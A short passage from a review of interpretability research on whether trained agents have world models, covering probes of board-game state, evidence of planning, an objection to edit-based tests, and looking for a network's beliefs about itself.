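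Some researchers have looked inside networks that do act. Richens and colleagues cite work that recovers the state of a board game from a network's activity. They also cite studies, including one by Bush and colleagues from 2025, that found evidence of planning in agents trained without an explicit model. But they question using edits to prove that an agent has a world model. Such tests require the agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly to the edited state, which they argue already assumes that it has a causal model. This objection is weaker when researchers calculate the expected output in advance and the test can fail, as it did in two of Ehrlich and colleagues' loops.

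Baltieri and colleagues suggest also looking for beliefs that a network may have about itself or its interaction with the environment. For a trained policy, this could matter more than finding an exact belief about the hidden state, which good behaviour doesn't always require. For example, Hansen's three-state controller for the marketing problem is optimal, but a probe for the exact probability that consumers prefer the brand would always have some error.
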